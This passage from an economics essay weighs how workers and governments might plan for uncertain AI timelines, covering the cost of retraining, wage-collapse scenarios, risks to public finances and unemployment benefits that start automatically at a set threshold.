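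A worker who retrains, unlike the developer, loses money if AI advances sooner than expected. Suppose a two-year course costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay and then raises pay by $15,000 a year. If the higher pay lasts for 20 years, the worker gains $240,000 after costs. If AI takes over the work before the course ends, the worker loses the $60,000. If these are the only two outcomes, the course is worth taking when the chance of the first is above 20%. Each extra year before AI takes over the work adds $15,000, so a few months matter much less to the worker than to the developer.

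The course also has to leave the worker better off than the job they would otherwise do, and AI may affect that job too. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, all wages collapse after about three years. In another, AI quickly automates many tasks but cannot do others. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around year 9, once there is enough new capital to make labor scarce again. Someone who finished a three-year course near the start of the collapse might wait about six years to benefit, which would be easier for a 25-year-old than for a 58-year-old.

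Choosing what to train for can reduce the risk more than a better forecast of when AI will level off. Jones and Tonetti mention work that people will probably still do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. Training for such work should pay off whether AI levels off next year or in five years, though wages might still fall if too many displaced workers trained for it too.

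Governments have to plan for both harm and lost income, which may arrive at different times. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large economic gains will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP but still let someone attack the financial system. A government that waited for a jump in growth before preparing for such attacks would therefore start too late.

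Public finances are at risk whether AI advances faster or slower than expected. In Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, wages collapse while output soars, so a government that depends on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. A government that borrowed in expectation of 18% growth would be left with the debt if AI leveled off early. Rising debt already leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, according to the Bank of England, and AI investment may be pushing up the interest they pay.

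Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains if full automation is on its way, but the country would give up a growing share of output. If AI was about to level off anyway, the country would lose output to prevent a wage collapse that would not have happened.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that policy has to be adaptive because these scenarios differ so widely. One way is to pass a law now that takes effect only when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. For example, a law could extend unemployment benefits automatically if total wages fell by 3% within a year while output was growing. If AI leveled off early, such a law would cost almost nothing. If wages fell sooner than expected, the extended benefits would start within months, without the need for a new law.
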